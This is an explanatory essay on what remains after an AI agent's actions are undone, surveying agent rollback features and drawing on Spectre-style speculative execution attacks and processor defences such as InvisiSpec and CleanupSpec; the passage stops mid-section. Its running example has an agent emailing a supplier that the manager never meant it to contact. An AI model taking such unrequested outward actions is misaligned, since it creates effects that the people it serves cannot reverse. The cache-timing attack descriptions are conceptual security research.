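# What remains after an AI agent's action is undone, and what speculative execution attacks teach about it

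## What an undo restores and what it leaves

Rolling back an AI agent means returning some of what it changed to an earlier, saved version. Many products that let language models act on files and services now offer this, usually as a command named undo, rewind or restore. The command restores the things it covers, but often does not return the world to where it would have been without the agent.

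An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Each action is a tool call, a request to a program or service to do something such as run a search, edit a file or make a payment. A program called the harness passes on the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides what tool calls change into local state, meaning files and running programs on the machine where the agent works, and remote state, which belongs to services that other people run.

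Undo depends on a checkpoint, a saved copy of some state, and a rollback is the return to it. Agents also need rollback to explore. A coding agent may try several fixes for one bug, each in its own branch, a line of work that begins before anyone knows whether it is worth keeping. The decision to keep a branch is a commit. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a file system built for this purpose, in which each branch writes its changes to a separate layer above the original files. When the first branch commits, the system copies its layer into the shared files and invalidates the competing branches. To abandon a branch, the system deletes its layer. Creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds in their tests, so an agent can try and discard a great many. For files, this is about as complete as an undo can be, because an abandoned branch never changed the originals.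 But the prototype isolates only files, and Wang and Zheng state that network traffic and other external effects remain after a branch is abandoned.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to prepare to change suppliers. The agent edits the firm's price file, searches an outside service for rival suppliers, and emails the current supplier to ask how much notice the contract requires. The manager never meant for it to email anyone, so he presses undo. This restores the price file, but the search service still has the queries in its log, and the supplier has read the email and now expects to lose the contract.

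### What current undo features cover

Coding agents have the most developed undo features, and their makers treat the files and the conversation as separate things to restore. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can rewind the code, the conversation or both. Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, offers the same choice. If the user rewinds only the conversation, the edited files remain but the model loses all record of having edited them. If the user rewinds only the files, the model still has a record of edits that have been undone, and Google advises users that they may then have to tell the model what happened. The file rewind in the developer kit for Claude Code restores only the files on disk and, by design, leaves the whole conversation in place. In the coding tool Kiro, restoring a checkpoint takes the conversation back along with the files, so that the model's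 context matches what is on disk, according to Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind*.

Tools also differ in which files they restore. Claude Code tracks edits the agent makes with its own editing tools. It does not track changes made by shell commands, which are typed instructions that can move, delete or rewrite files directly, and it usually misses edits by subagents, the helpers to which the main agent delegates work. Gemini CLI and Kiro also miss changes made by shell commands. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent instead returns the entire workspace to the snapshot, which reverses shell commands but also reverses any edits the user has made by hand and deletes every file created since. Either policy can hurt the purchasing manager. Claude Code's rewind would leave the new prices in place if the agent had changed the price file through a shell command, and Copilot's would erase any correction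 the manager had made by hand since the snapshot.

The ability to undo can also expire. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session, and by default it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Rolling back to a checkpoint can restore less of a database than the product's description suggests. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint as a "complete snapshot" of an application, including its files, its conversation with the agent and the contents of its database. But a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user ticks a box, and the box covers only the development copy. Restoring the production database, which holds live data, requires a separate procedure. Leaving the database alone by default is sensible, because real customers may have placed orders after the checkpoint.

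Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a framework that supplies the loop and record-keeping for programmers who build their own agents. When a developer names a request to undo, ADK reverses the effects of that request and all later ones on the session's own state and stored artifacts. It doesn't change state that belongs to the user across sessions or to the application as a whole. ADK's *Rewind sessions for agents* warns developers that they are responsible for restoring any external systems their tools touch. The rewound requests also remain in the log for debugging and auditing. The model "forgets" them only because the framework leaves them out when it assembles the model's next input.

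The company LangChain calls the version in its LangGraph framework "time travel." The developer picks a checkpoint and either replays from it or forks, which means changing something in the saved state and continuing along a new path. LangChain notes that forking "does not roll back a thread"; the original history stays intact. Steps before the checkpoint do not run again, because their results are saved. Steps after it do, including requests to outside services, and they may return different results. In the purchasing manager's case, going back to a point before the search would put a second set of queries in the search company's log and could send the supplier a second email, perhaps in different words.

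No feature in this group reaches the outside service or the supplier. Guo and colleagues compared nine existing systems and found that those which save framework state or whole working environments leave out remote state. They note that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 agent frameworks and traces the same limit to their basic design, which saves and restores only local state. Guo and colleagues' own system, Planarian, narrows the gap by compensation, a second action meant to offset the first. Before the agent changes a row in a remote database, a program between the two records the old values so that a rollback can write them back. The prototype does this for database operations and refuses any request it cannot compensate for, so it would have blocked the email to the supplier.

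### Residue

Residue is any difference, after a rollback, between the world as it is and the world as it would be if the agent had never taken the action. This is harder to check than a difference from a saved file, because the world without the action never existed, but there are good reasons to accept the difficulty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) faced the same choice in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, where they looked for a way to penalise software agents for needless damage. Damage has to be measured against some other state, and the obvious candidate is the state in which the agent started. In one of their toy worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Compared with the starting state, the eaten dish counts as a disruption, and an agent that learned under this penalty moved the dish off the belt so that nobody could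 eat it. The alternative is to compare the present with the world in which the agent did nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

The version Krakovna and colleagues prefer changes less of the past. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action, with everything before that left as it was. This fits undo well, since the manager wants to reverse particular steps and has no objection to the rest of the agent's work. They also found that a comparison at one moment misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, for example, the vase is still whole one step later. They therefore compare what happens over time with and without the action. The effects of the supplier's email should also be compared over time, because it may have done the firm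 no harm by the day of the undo, but a month later the supplier may have promised its spare stock to somebody else.

A little notation shows how much less "the saved state matches" asserts. Let *A*(*t*) be the world at time *t* after the agent has acted and the user has pressed undo, and *N*(*t*) the world at the same time had the agent not acted. Residue is any difference between *A*(*t*) and *N*(*t*). A checkpoint covers only part of the world. Write *c* for that part, and *W*₀ for the world at the moment of saving. A successful restore establishes that

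*c*(*A*(*t*)) = *c*(*W*₀).

This leaves out whatever *c* does not cover, and it compares the present with the past instead of with *N*(*t*).

Whoever designs the checkpoint decides what *c* covers. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 12 agent systems by this "recovery boundary". Some save only the framework's own records, such as messages and task progress. Others save the project files. A few save a whole machine, including its disk, memory and running programs. Designers also leave things out within each kind. For example, Hermes, a general-purpose agent, excludes any single file above 10 megabytes from its snapshots. In Wu and colleagues' model, a rollback leaves the outside world in its current state even when the checkpoint covers every part of the agent system. The agent therefore resumes with some parts restored to the time of the checkpoint, other parts as they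 were when they last changed, and the outside world as it is now.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports a small, clean experiment that shows the mistake of judging an undo by comparison with the past. An agent edited a text file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the experimenters restored the file from a copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four variants, the restored file matched the saved copy but lacked the other writer's change, which would still be there if the agent had never acted. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work. When the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

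The same tests also found leftovers within what an undo seems to cover. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a table in SQLite, a common database program, and then deleted the table. If the table had used automatic numbering, an empty internal table remained. In Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their files, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the markers of a merge that had been in progress. The tests covered chosen cases, with two sample texts each, so they don't measure how often this happens. They show that an undo command can work as documented and still leave a difference. Even "exact" recovery in the Git tests was exact only within what the experimenters chose to compare, which excluded the logs where Git keeps traces of abandoned versions.

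Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action fully restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program that wants it back must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The price file meets these conditions if nobody outside the firm opened it. The email fails the last one. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

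### Where residue sits

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier length, and the world, which it can restore only in part. Cutting back the context determines what the model will read next, but data from the undone steps remains inside the machine. ADK keeps the rewound requests in its log, and LangGraph keeps the abandoned history. Replit lets users "roll forward" again after a rollback, which is possible only because the version they gave up is still in storage. The server that runs the model may also hold intermediate results from text the harness has since removed.

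Traces also remain in outside systems. The search company has its log, and the email has passed through mail servers that the firm does not control. In its *UX Proposal*, a long-term idea for its platform for software teams, GitLab explains that when an agent posts a comment or creates an issue, notifications and automatic messages to other programs go out at once, and there is no built-in undo. GitLab proposes to hold back everything an agent writes until the user has reviewed and committed it, while reads would still run on real data. This design would have stopped the email, but if it treated a web search as a read, as seems natural, the search for rivals would have gone out before the manager saw anything to approve.

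The further a trace is from the firm's own systems, the less power the firm has to remove it. The firm can delete its own logs if it knows where they are, but only the search company can delete the queries. Nobody can delete what the supplier now understands and expects, because no checkpoint covers a person's mind. A message asking the supplier to ignore the last one gives the supplier more information. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that rollback is the rarest capability among agents that keep long-term memory, and that reversing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still.

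Simha Sethumadhavan of Columbia University points out in Computer Architecture Today that processor designers define exactly which state counts as visible and committed, while agents have no such definition. That definition let researchers look for effects outside the committed state, which is why processors are the best-studied case of incomplete undo. In 2018, the Spectre attack showed that work a processor had correctly discarded could still leak information through traces in its caches.

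## How Spectre reads data from discarded computation

Modern processors start a lot of work before they know whether the program needs it. Programs are full of tests that decide which instructions come next, such as whether a requested position lies inside a table. A test may depend on a number in main memory, which can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. An Intel Skylake processor can start four instructions per cycle, according to Hill, Masters and colleagues in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (2019). If it sat idle for 300 cycles, it would miss the chance to start up to 1,200 instructions.

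The processor uses this wait for speculative execution, which *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) describes. It guesses the result of the test, saves a checkpoint of its registers (the few storage slots that hold the values it is working on) and runs ahead along the guessed path. The guess comes from a predictor, a circuit that records the results of recent tests and assumes that the next ones will go the same way. When the number arrives, the processor checks the guess. If the guess was right, it commits the results, and the program has gained the time it would have spent waiting. If the guess was wrong, it reloads the registers from the checkpoint and takes the other path, having lost about as much time as it would have by idling.

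The processor also keeps unconfirmed results separate from the program's real data. It tracks instructions in progress in a structure called the reorder buffer, which holds up to 224 instructions on Skylake, and makes a result final only when every earlier instruction has finished. Writes to memory wait in a queue until then, much as Wang and Zheng's file system keeps each branch's changes in a separate layer. After a wrong guess, the processor clears the abandoned instructions from the buffer, and their writes never reach the program's memory.

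Registers and memory make up the architectural state, whose contents the designers guarantee to programs. The rest is microarchitectural state, which includes the predictor's records and the caches. A cache holds copies of recently used memory in blocks called lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes, and delivers them about 100 times faster than main memory. Whether data is in the cache affects how long a computation takes but not its result, so the processor leaves a line in the cache even if a wrong guess brought it there.

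### From a wrong guess to a readable trace

Suppose a program keeps a table of 16 entries and looks one up on request, after checking that the requested position is inside the table. The program also keeps a secret elsewhere in its memory, such as part of an encryption key. Without speculation, the check protects the secret because the program reads nothing when the requested position is outside the table.

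An attacker first makes a series of valid requests, which train the predictor to predict that the next request will also pass the test. Then the attacker requests a position far outside the table, chosen to match the location of the secret. If the table's length is not in the cache, the processor has to wait for it before it can complete the test. In the meantime, it predicts that the request is valid and executes the code that follows.

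The processor reads the secret on the guessed path. This reveals nothing yet, because the value is in a register that the processor is about to restore. The secret can leak if the program then uses the value to choose an entry in a second table, because the processor fetches that entry from memory, and which line enters the cache depends on the secret.

The table's length now arrives, and the processor finds that its guess was wrong. It restores the registers and takes the path for invalid requests, so the program still does what its programmer intended. But the new line is still in the cache. If the attacker's own program shares that cache, it can identify the line by timing, because cached data arrives sooner than uncached data. The attacker's program is an observer in the sense that matters for undo, because it detects an effect of the discarded work and is not itself affected by the rollback.

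Kocher and colleagues found a second way to cause a wrong guess. Some instructions jump to an address that the program computes as it runs, and the processor guesses the address from past jumps. The predictors they tested did not distinguish one program's jumps from another's. An attacker could therefore train the predictor from a separate program and make the victim speculatively run a fragment of code that it would never otherwise have run at that point.

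In both cases, the victim reads only memory that the processor allows it to read. The program in the example is allowed to read its own key, and the rule against reading past the end of the table exists only in its software. Meltdown, a related attack disclosed at the same time, instead relied on processors, many of them Intel's, that ran ahead past a failed permission check and so let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory. Hill and colleagues judged that new hardware could fix Meltdown fairly directly by changing how it handles the permission check. They expected the table attack to be much harder to stop in hardware, because the processor has no information about limits that exist only in a program's software.

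### One secret bit

Hill and colleagues illustrate the attack with a version in which one bit of the secret, *s*, selects one of two cache lines, *L*₀ or *L*₁. Neither line is in the cache at the start. The processor guesses wrongly, reads *s*, loads *L*₀ if *s* is 0 or *L*₁ if *s* is 1, and then rolls back.

The registers and memory are now identical in the two cases, except for the secret itself, which the observer cannot read. The cache holds *L*₀ in one case and *L*₁ in the other. An observer who thinks both values of *s* are equally likely starts with one bit of uncertainty. Inspecting all the registers and readable memory doesn't reduce that uncertainty, but finding out which line is in the cache reduces it to zero.

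Timing measurements are noisy, which slows the leak but doesn't prevent it. If the attacker picks the wrong line one time in ten, a single attempt leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and further attempts reduce it towards zero. To read larger secrets, the attacker only has to use more lines. A byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker who can tell 256 lines apart learns eight bits at a time.

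If the processor had waited for the test, neither line would be in the cache, so the discarded work leaves residue whatever the secret is. The secret leaks because the line left in the cache depends on *s*. If the discarded instructions had loaded *L*₀ in both cases, the observer could have learned that the processor had guessed wrongly, but nothing about *s*.

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which many microarchitectural states correspond to each architectural state. In one example, a program receives a bit and then "forgets" it, ending in the same architectural state whether the bit was 0 or 1. But its possible final microarchitectural states fall into two separate groups, one for each value, so anyone who can tell the groups apart, sometimes with only a clock, can recover the bit. The model contains no randomness and, at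 this stage, no speculation, so neither is needed for a machine to retain the bit. With speculation, the bit can come from data the program was never supposed to access.

### What the first attacks read

Researchers at Google's Project Zero had independently found some of the same results that Kocher and colleagues published in January 2018. Kocher's team wrote a test program in C that ran directly on the processor and read about 10 kilobytes per second on a Surface Pro 3, a Microsoft tablet with an Intel chip. At that speed, an attacker who knows where a 32-byte encryption key is stored can read it in about three milliseconds. The team also measured how far the processor would run on a wrong guess, and the leak still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the conditional test and the reads that exposed the secret.

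"Spectre Attacks: Exploiting Speculative Execution" describes another demonstration, which used a small Windows program that generated a random key and used it repeatedly. The program contained nothing intended to help an attacker. A separate program was able to read its memory, even though the operating system should have prevented this.

The browser demonstration probably mattered to more people, because a browser runs code from every site its user visits. Browsers confine this code to keep it from reading the rest of their memory. Kocher and colleagues wrote a script in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Chrome's developers had already reduced the precision of the clock that web pages could use, to discourage timing attacks, but the researchers built a precise enough clock from another browser feature.

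The attacks worked on three generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen, and on ARM-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. Kocher and colleagues considered the main danger to be an attacker who can run code on the victim's own processor, and this requirement still limits attackers. Hill and colleagues describe a later attack, NetSpectre, that works over a network without running any code on the victim's machine. It obtained less than one bit per minute, so reading the same 32-byte key would take more than four hours.

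None of these attacks changed the victim's data. Kocher and colleagues note that speculative execution endangers the secrecy of memory and registers but not their integrity. Restoring the registers still stopped wrong guesses from corrupting a program's results, as it always had.

### A promise that did not mention timing

The processors that leaked data met their specification, so Mcilroy and colleagues call the problem a design flaw rather than a bug. The specification is the instruction set architecture, which lists the instructions a processor accepts and defines what each one does to registers and memory. Since IBM's System/360 in 1964, designers have defined a correct processor by these effects alone, regardless of how long the instructions take. This lets the same program run on a cheap, slow chip and on an expensive, fast one.

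*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) defines the full state of a processor as a pair (*a*, *m*), where *a* is the architectural part and *m* the microarchitectural part. A simple processor is correct if the values of *a*, observed each time an instruction becomes final, form exactly the sequence that the instruction set prescribes, and if *a* never changes in between. This condition does not limit what *m* contains at the end or how many cycles pass between one instruction and the next, so a correct processor can still have a secret-dependent line in its cache.

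A correct processor can leak information even without speculation. Reineke gives the example of a simple chip that takes 32 cycles to do a division, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The chip follows its instruction set on every division, but anyone who times it can learn something about the divisor.

Processor designers had some warning about side channels. Hill and colleagues recall a 1970s attack on TENEX, an operating system that compared a typed password with the stored one character by character and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker who could tell how far the comparison had got could guess the password one character at a time. The US Department of Defense raised concerns about such side channels in the security criteria it issued between 1983 and 1985, but many processor designers outside the security field considered them a modest concern.

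Before Spectre, that view was fairly reasonable, because timing attacks had only ever exposed data that a program was actually using. Programmers could therefore concentrate on the few programs that handled valuable secrets. Cryptographers developed a discipline called constant-time programming, which *SoK* (Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2021) summarises in three rules: a secret must not determine which instructions run, influence which memory addresses the program uses, or go into an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs. The program with the 16-entry table obeys all three rules if the table contains only public data, because in ordinary execution it never handles a secret. Spectre can still make it leak a key from elsewhere in its memory.

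Programmers cannot fix this by studying their own code. The same program may leak on one processor and not on another, and manufacturers do not publish enough about how their chips work for anyone to be sure which ones are safe. A future chip could also introduce a new leak while still conforming to its instruction set. Kocher and colleagues concluded that instruction sets would have to specify what a processor may reveal. Mark Hill, who led the 2019 review, went further in a *Technical Perspective* for *Communications of the ACM*. He called for a new kind of architecture whose implementations could be proved not to leak information, though he conceded that this might not be completely possible.

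Reineke describes leakage contracts, the form that such a promise is now taking. A leakage contract lists what each instruction may reveal, such as the address of a memory access. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs that an attacker can tell apart also differ in what the contract allows to leak. The table program is safe under a contract that covers only ordinary execution, because that execution never uses a secret address. A processor that leaks the key through a wrong guess therefore violates the contract, even though it still implements the instruction set correctly. But contracts cannot make every program safe. A program that deliberately waits longer when a secret bit is 1 will leak that bit on any reasonable processor.

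### Speculative non-interference

A program's ordinary execution may already reveal something, so a test for Spectre has to separate what speculation adds. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2018), in *SPECTECTOR*, do this with a property called speculative non-interference. It holds for a program if, for all starting states *x* and *y*:

if *x* ≈ₚ *y* and *seq*(*x*) = *seq*(*y*), then *spec*ₒ(*x*) = *spec*ₒ(*y*).

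A starting state is the full contents of registers and memory before the program runs. The policy *p* lists the registers and memory locations that the observer already knows or controls. *x* ≈ₚ *y* means the two states match on everything in that list, so they can differ only in secrets. *seq*(*x*) is the record an observer would obtain if the program ran from *x* without speculation, and *spec*ₒ(*x*) is the record with speculation. The predictor *o* determines each guess and how many instructions run before the processor checks it.

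The definition requires that if two runs differ only in secrets and look the same to an observer without speculation, they also look the same with it. The observer sees which instructions run and which memory addresses they use, but not the values stored there. This standard simplification covers leaks through the cache without requiring a model of any particular cache.

The one-bit example fails the test. Let *x* and *y* be identical except that the secret is 0 in *x* and 1 in *y*. Without speculation, the request fails the check on the table's length and the program stops in both cases, so *seq*(*x*) = *seq*(*y*). With speculation, both records contain a guess, a read at the secret's address, a second read and a rollback. The records differ because the address of the second read depends on the secret.

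Guarnieri and colleagues also prove that rollback works as designers intended. If you take the record of a speculative run and delete everything between each wrong guess and its rollback, along with the markers for guesses and commits, you get exactly the record of the ordinary run. But an observer who was watching during the speculative run still has what they saw between each wrong guess and its rollback.

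Speculative non-interference compares a program's behavior with and without speculation, so it rules out only the leaks that speculation adds. The program that waits longer when the secret is 1 can pass, because its two runs already look different without speculation, and the property applies only to runs that look the same without it. Constant-time programming addresses leaks that occur without speculation.

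Using the formula also requires an assumption about the predictor, because manufacturers keep their designs private. Guarnieri and colleagues assume the worst case, a predictor that gets every test wrong, but adjust it for tests that sit inside other tests. Without the adjustment, the method can miss leaks, because a wrong guess on the outer test followed by a right guess on the inner one may take the processor further down the forbidden path than two wrong guesses would. They therefore do not count time spent on the inner mistake against the outer one. They prove that a program which passes is safe for every predictor that runs ahead no further than a set limit. The limit in their case studies was 200 instructions, close to the 188 that Kocher and colleagues had inserted. Their tool found all the known leaks in 15 variants of the table program, as well as places where compilers had added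 unnecessary protection.

The 2018 property covered only wrong guesses about tests, but processors guess about other things too. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to these other guesses. It models five kinds of speculation separately: tests, computed jumps, writes to memory that a later read may bypass, and two ways a processor can go wrong when a subroutine returns. It also provides a way to combine the models and presents 18 combinations.

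Two kinds of wrong guess can together leak a secret that neither leaks alone. In an example from Fabian and colleagues, a program stores the address of a secret and then replaces it with the address of some public data. Later code would read whatever the stored address points to and leak it, but that code runs only if a test passes, and the test fails. If the processor guesses only the test wrongly, it runs this code but reads the public data. If it wrongly assumes only that the replacement does not affect the later read, it would use the old address, but the failed test keeps it from reaching the code. If it makes both mistakes, it reads the secret and leaves a trace in the cache. Fabian and colleagues prove that a program that is safe under a combined model is safe under each of its parts. The example shows that the reverse does not hold, so checking one mechanism at a time is not enough.

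These proofs depend on how well the models match real chips. If a wrongly guessed jump could land anywhere, nearly every interesting program would fail, so Fabian and colleagues allow such jumps to land only at places the compiler has marked. Recent Intel and ARM processors have hardware to enforce those marks, and the proof relies on that hardware also working during speculation. Researchers also keep discovering new kinds of guess. For example, some Intel processors begin certain divisions by assuming that the upper half of a long number is zero. The general template can describe such a guess, but nobody can include it in a proof until someone discovers that processors make it.

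## Attempts to hide, undo or isolate speculation in processors

Turning off speculative execution would stop Spectre but slow processors intolerably, as Saileshwar and Qureshi explain in *CleanupSpec* (2019). They note that a defence only has to stop one step of the attack: reading the secret, leaving a trace of it in the cache, or detecting that trace.

Researchers have proposed processors that keep speculative work out of the cache, clean the cache after a wrong guess, or hold back risky instructions until the processor has checked its guess. Most of these designs have run only in simulators. Chip makers and software companies, which had to protect machines already in use, have mainly cleared the predictor's records or tried to separate attackers from their victims. All of these defences depend on assumptions about what an observer can detect, and many of those assumptions have turned out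 to be wrong.

### Hiding speculative loads

InvisiSpec, which Mengjia Yan and colleagues proposed in 2018, splits each speculative load (an instruction that reads from memory) in two. The first load brings the value to the core, the part of the chip that runs the program, without changing the caches. If the guess was right, a second load reads the same data again and puts it in the cache as usual. Otherwise, the second load never happens and the cache holds no trace of the first.

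This slows programs down because most guesses are right, so most loads happen twice. The core also has to wait for the second load before it can make the result final. A chip with several cores records which core has a copy of which data, so that it can notify a core when another core changes that data. An invisible load is not recorded, so the core needs the second load to check whether the data has changed. Saileshwar and Qureshi ran InvisiSpec's public code on 19 standard test programs and measured an average slowdown of 67.5%. The InvisiSpec team then told them that a bug in the simulation had delayed data unnecessarily, and that a corrected version slowed programs by 15%.

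InvisiSpec and several later designs relied on the assumption that a discarded load is harmless as long as it does not change the cache directly. In *Speculative Interference Attacks*, Behnia, Yu and colleagues (2021) showed that a discarded load can still change the cache indirectly, through loads that the processor keeps. Processors run instructions out of order, so instructions that they will later discard may run at the same time as earlier ones that they will keep. Because both use the same circuits, the discarded instructions can delay the earlier ones by an amount that depends on the secret.

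Suppose two loads, X and Y, come before the wrong guess in the program, so the processor will keep both. If the secret bit is 1, the discarded instructions delay X, and it reaches the cache after Y. If the bit is 0, X arrives first. A cache tracks how its lines have been used to choose which one to drop next, so the order of X and Y can change the cache's state in a way that an observer can detect later. InvisiSpec doesn't prevent this, because both loads are part of the program's correct execution.

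Behnia and colleagues demonstrated this interference on a commercial Intel processor. The discarded instructions delayed earlier ones by about 80 cycles, and a program on a different core could read the result. The chip did not have InvisiSpec built in, so the experiment did not test a finished defence.

They also defined what complete hiding would require. Let *E* be any run of the processor and *NoSpec*(*E*) the run that would have taken place if the processor had never guessed wrongly. Let *C* be the sequence of visible requests that reach the shared cache. Hiding is complete if, for every *E*,

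*C*(*E*) = *C*(*NoSpec*(*E*)).

This comparison between what happened and what would have happened without the discarded work also defines residue. But here it covers only a small part of the world. *C* lists the requests in order, but not their arrival times.

A processor can meet this condition by holding back every instruction until no earlier guess can cause a rollback. In simulations by Behnia and colleagues, programs took 1.58 times as long when this rule applied only to guesses about which instructions come next, and 5.38 times as long when it applied to every kind of speculation. The reported overheads of earlier hiding designs were below 5% and below 20% for the same two cases. Behnia and colleagues also sketched a lower-overhead alternative, in which a later instruction can never delay an earlier one, but left it to future work.

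Hiding speculation also turned out to be hard to implement correctly. *AMuLeT* (Fu, Klein and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tests defences automatically in a simulator. It runs short random programs with many different inputs and looks for pairs of runs that should be indistinguishable under a leakage contract but leave the caches in different states. It found a leak in InvisiSpec's public code in about two seconds. When the cache was full, the code evicted a line to make room for a speculative load, which was supposed to leave the cache unchanged. The missing line revealed the load's address.

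Adding one condition to the code fixed this, and another round of tests found nothing. Fu and colleagues then shrank parts of the simulated processor, so that it could track only two outstanding memory requests at a time instead of 256. This made loads compete much more often, and the tool found a new form of speculative interference. A small correction can't remove it, because it follows from InvisiSpec's design. Fu and colleagues expect that GhostMinion, a later design that stops later loads from delaying earlier ones, would block it.

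### Undoing changes to the cache

Saileshwar and Qureshi's design, CleanupSpec, lets speculative loads use the cache normally and cleans up only after a wrong guess. For every load, the processor records which caches gained a line and which line the load displaced from the small cache next to the core. After a wrong guess, it removes the new lines and restores the displaced ones.

Removing the new lines would not be enough, because each address can go in only a few places in the cache, and a new line usually pushes out an old one. An attacker whose data was in those places could notice that some of it was gone. CleanupSpec therefore also restores the lines that were pushed out of the small cache. In the larger cache that the cores share, tracking every displaced line would add too much overhead, so CleanupSpec scrambles where lines are placed instead. An attacker who finds a line missing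 there learns nothing about the line that replaced it.

CleanupSpec cannot reverse some changes. If one core has sole use of some data, a load from another core ends that sole use, which affects how quickly later requests finish. Saileshwar and Qureshi call the effect on the first core "non-reversible", so CleanupSpec delays any load that would cause it until the guess has proved right. Such loads made up 2.4% of the total in their tests. Wu and Qian (2020), in *ReversiSpec*, argue that both hiding and undoing are slow because the rules by which caches share data offer no way to reverse a speculative step, and they propose rules that allow it.

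An observer might also check the cache before the cleanup happens. If another core requests a cache line that a speculative load has just brought in, CleanupSpec makes the response take as long as it would if the line were not in the cache.

In simulation, CleanupSpec slowed 19 test programs by 5.1% on average and needed less than a kilobyte of extra storage per core. The slowdown was small because discarded loads rarely left much to clean up. More than 98% of them had either not started or had requested data that was already in the nearest cache. CleanupSpec also stopped a standard Spectre test program from recovering the secret, because the table entry that would have revealed it was as slow to read as the entries around it.

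### When the undo is the leak

The core stops taking in new instructions while CleanupSpec cleans up. Saileshwar and Qureshi considered whether an attacker could learn anything from the length of this pause. In their tests, a wrong guess stopped the core for an average of 25 cycles, 20 spent waiting for earlier loads to finish and five on the cleanup itself. They judged that the cleanup was so small a part of the pause that it would be hard to exploit, and wrote that it would not "practically leak information". They left a constant-time version to future work.

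In 2022, Mengming Li, Chenlu Miao, Yilong Yang and Kai Bu presented unXpec, an attack that infers secrets from how long the processor pauses to clean the cache after a wrong guess. The pause is longer when there are more changes to undo. Suppose the discarded instructions read one of two lines, depending on a secret bit. If the bit is 0, they read a line that is already in the cache, which leaves nothing to undo. If the bit is 1, they read a line that is not in the cache, so the processor loads it and later has to remove it and fetch back the line it displaced.

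Write *R*(*s*) for the contents of the cache after the rollback and *T*(*s*) for the time the rollback takes, where *s* is the secret bit. CleanupSpec is designed to ensure that

*R*(0) = *R*(1).

The attack works because *T*(1) is greater than *T*(0). In *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking*, a separate team, Li, Crowley and colleagues (2025), re-examined both the defence and the attack and reported a difference of 32 cycles in one example. Timing the pause is enough, so the attacker does not need to find any trace in the cache.

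Saileshwar and Qureshi's figure of five cycles was correct as an average over ordinary programs, but an attacker can choose a case in which the amount of cleaning depends heavily on the secret.

Fu and colleagues' tool found the same weakness independently, and its results show how the time CleanupSpec takes to remove one trace can cause another that lasts. In one pair of runs, the program's next write to memory came 21 cycles later in the run where CleanupSpec had something to clean. The processor used the extra time to read ahead past the end of the program, which brought additional lines into the instruction cache.

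The obvious repair is to make every rollback take the same time, whether or not there is anything to clean. Li and colleagues report that in the unXpec researchers' tests, programs slowed by 22.4% to 72.8% as the fixed pause rose from 25 to 65 cycles. Undoing had been fast because most wrong guesses left little to clean, but with a fixed pause they all take as long as the slow ones. On these figures, the slowdown is larger than the 15% reported for the corrected InvisiSpec, although the measurements come from different sets of test programs.

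As a compromise, Li and colleagues tried lengthening only some of the processor's rollbacks, chosen at random. They simulated a program with a random secret of 1,000 bits, in which the processor guessed wrong once for each bit. When the processor lengthened a tenth of its rollbacks, the attacker typically got 81% to 83% of the bits right. When it lengthened half of them, this fell to between 69% and 72%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The slowdown was proportional to the share of rollbacks lengthened.

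Random padding slows the attacker but doesn't stop the leak. If each reading is right 70% of the time, and errors are independent and equally likely for either value of the bit, an attacker who takes 21 readings and goes with the majority will be right about 97% of the time. Padding is useful mainly where the attacker gets few attempts or the secret changes often.

A rollback can leak information even when it leaves nothing to clean up. *ProSpeCT* (2023) considers a processor that guesses the value a load will return, for example 0, and continues with that value. If the memory contains 0, the processor commits the work. Otherwise it rolls back and repeats the instructions after the load, which takes extra cycles. If the value in memory is secret, an observer can tell from the timing whether a rollback took place, and therefore whether the value is 0.

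The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent drafts new prices and restores the old price file only if a supplier's confidential quote is too high. A colleague who sees that the file was restored learns that the quote was too high, even if the restored file matches the original exactly.

### Cleaning too little and too much

Timing aside, an undo has to remove exactly what the discarded work added. Fu and colleagues found two cases where CleanupSpec's public code removed too little. It recorded what to clean up after speculative reads but not after speculative writes, so the lines those writes brought in stayed in the cache. It also failed to clean up after requests that crossed the boundary between two cache lines. Both were programming errors in a research prototype, and Fu and colleagues eliminated the first by correcting the code.

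They also found a case, harder to fix, in which CleanupSpec cleans too much. Suppose a program contains a load that the processor will keep, followed by a load that it will discard, and both read the same cache line. If the processor runs the later load first, that load brings the line into the cache. After the wrong guess, CleanupSpec removes the line because a discarded load put it there. But the line should have stayed, because the kept load would have brought it in by itself.

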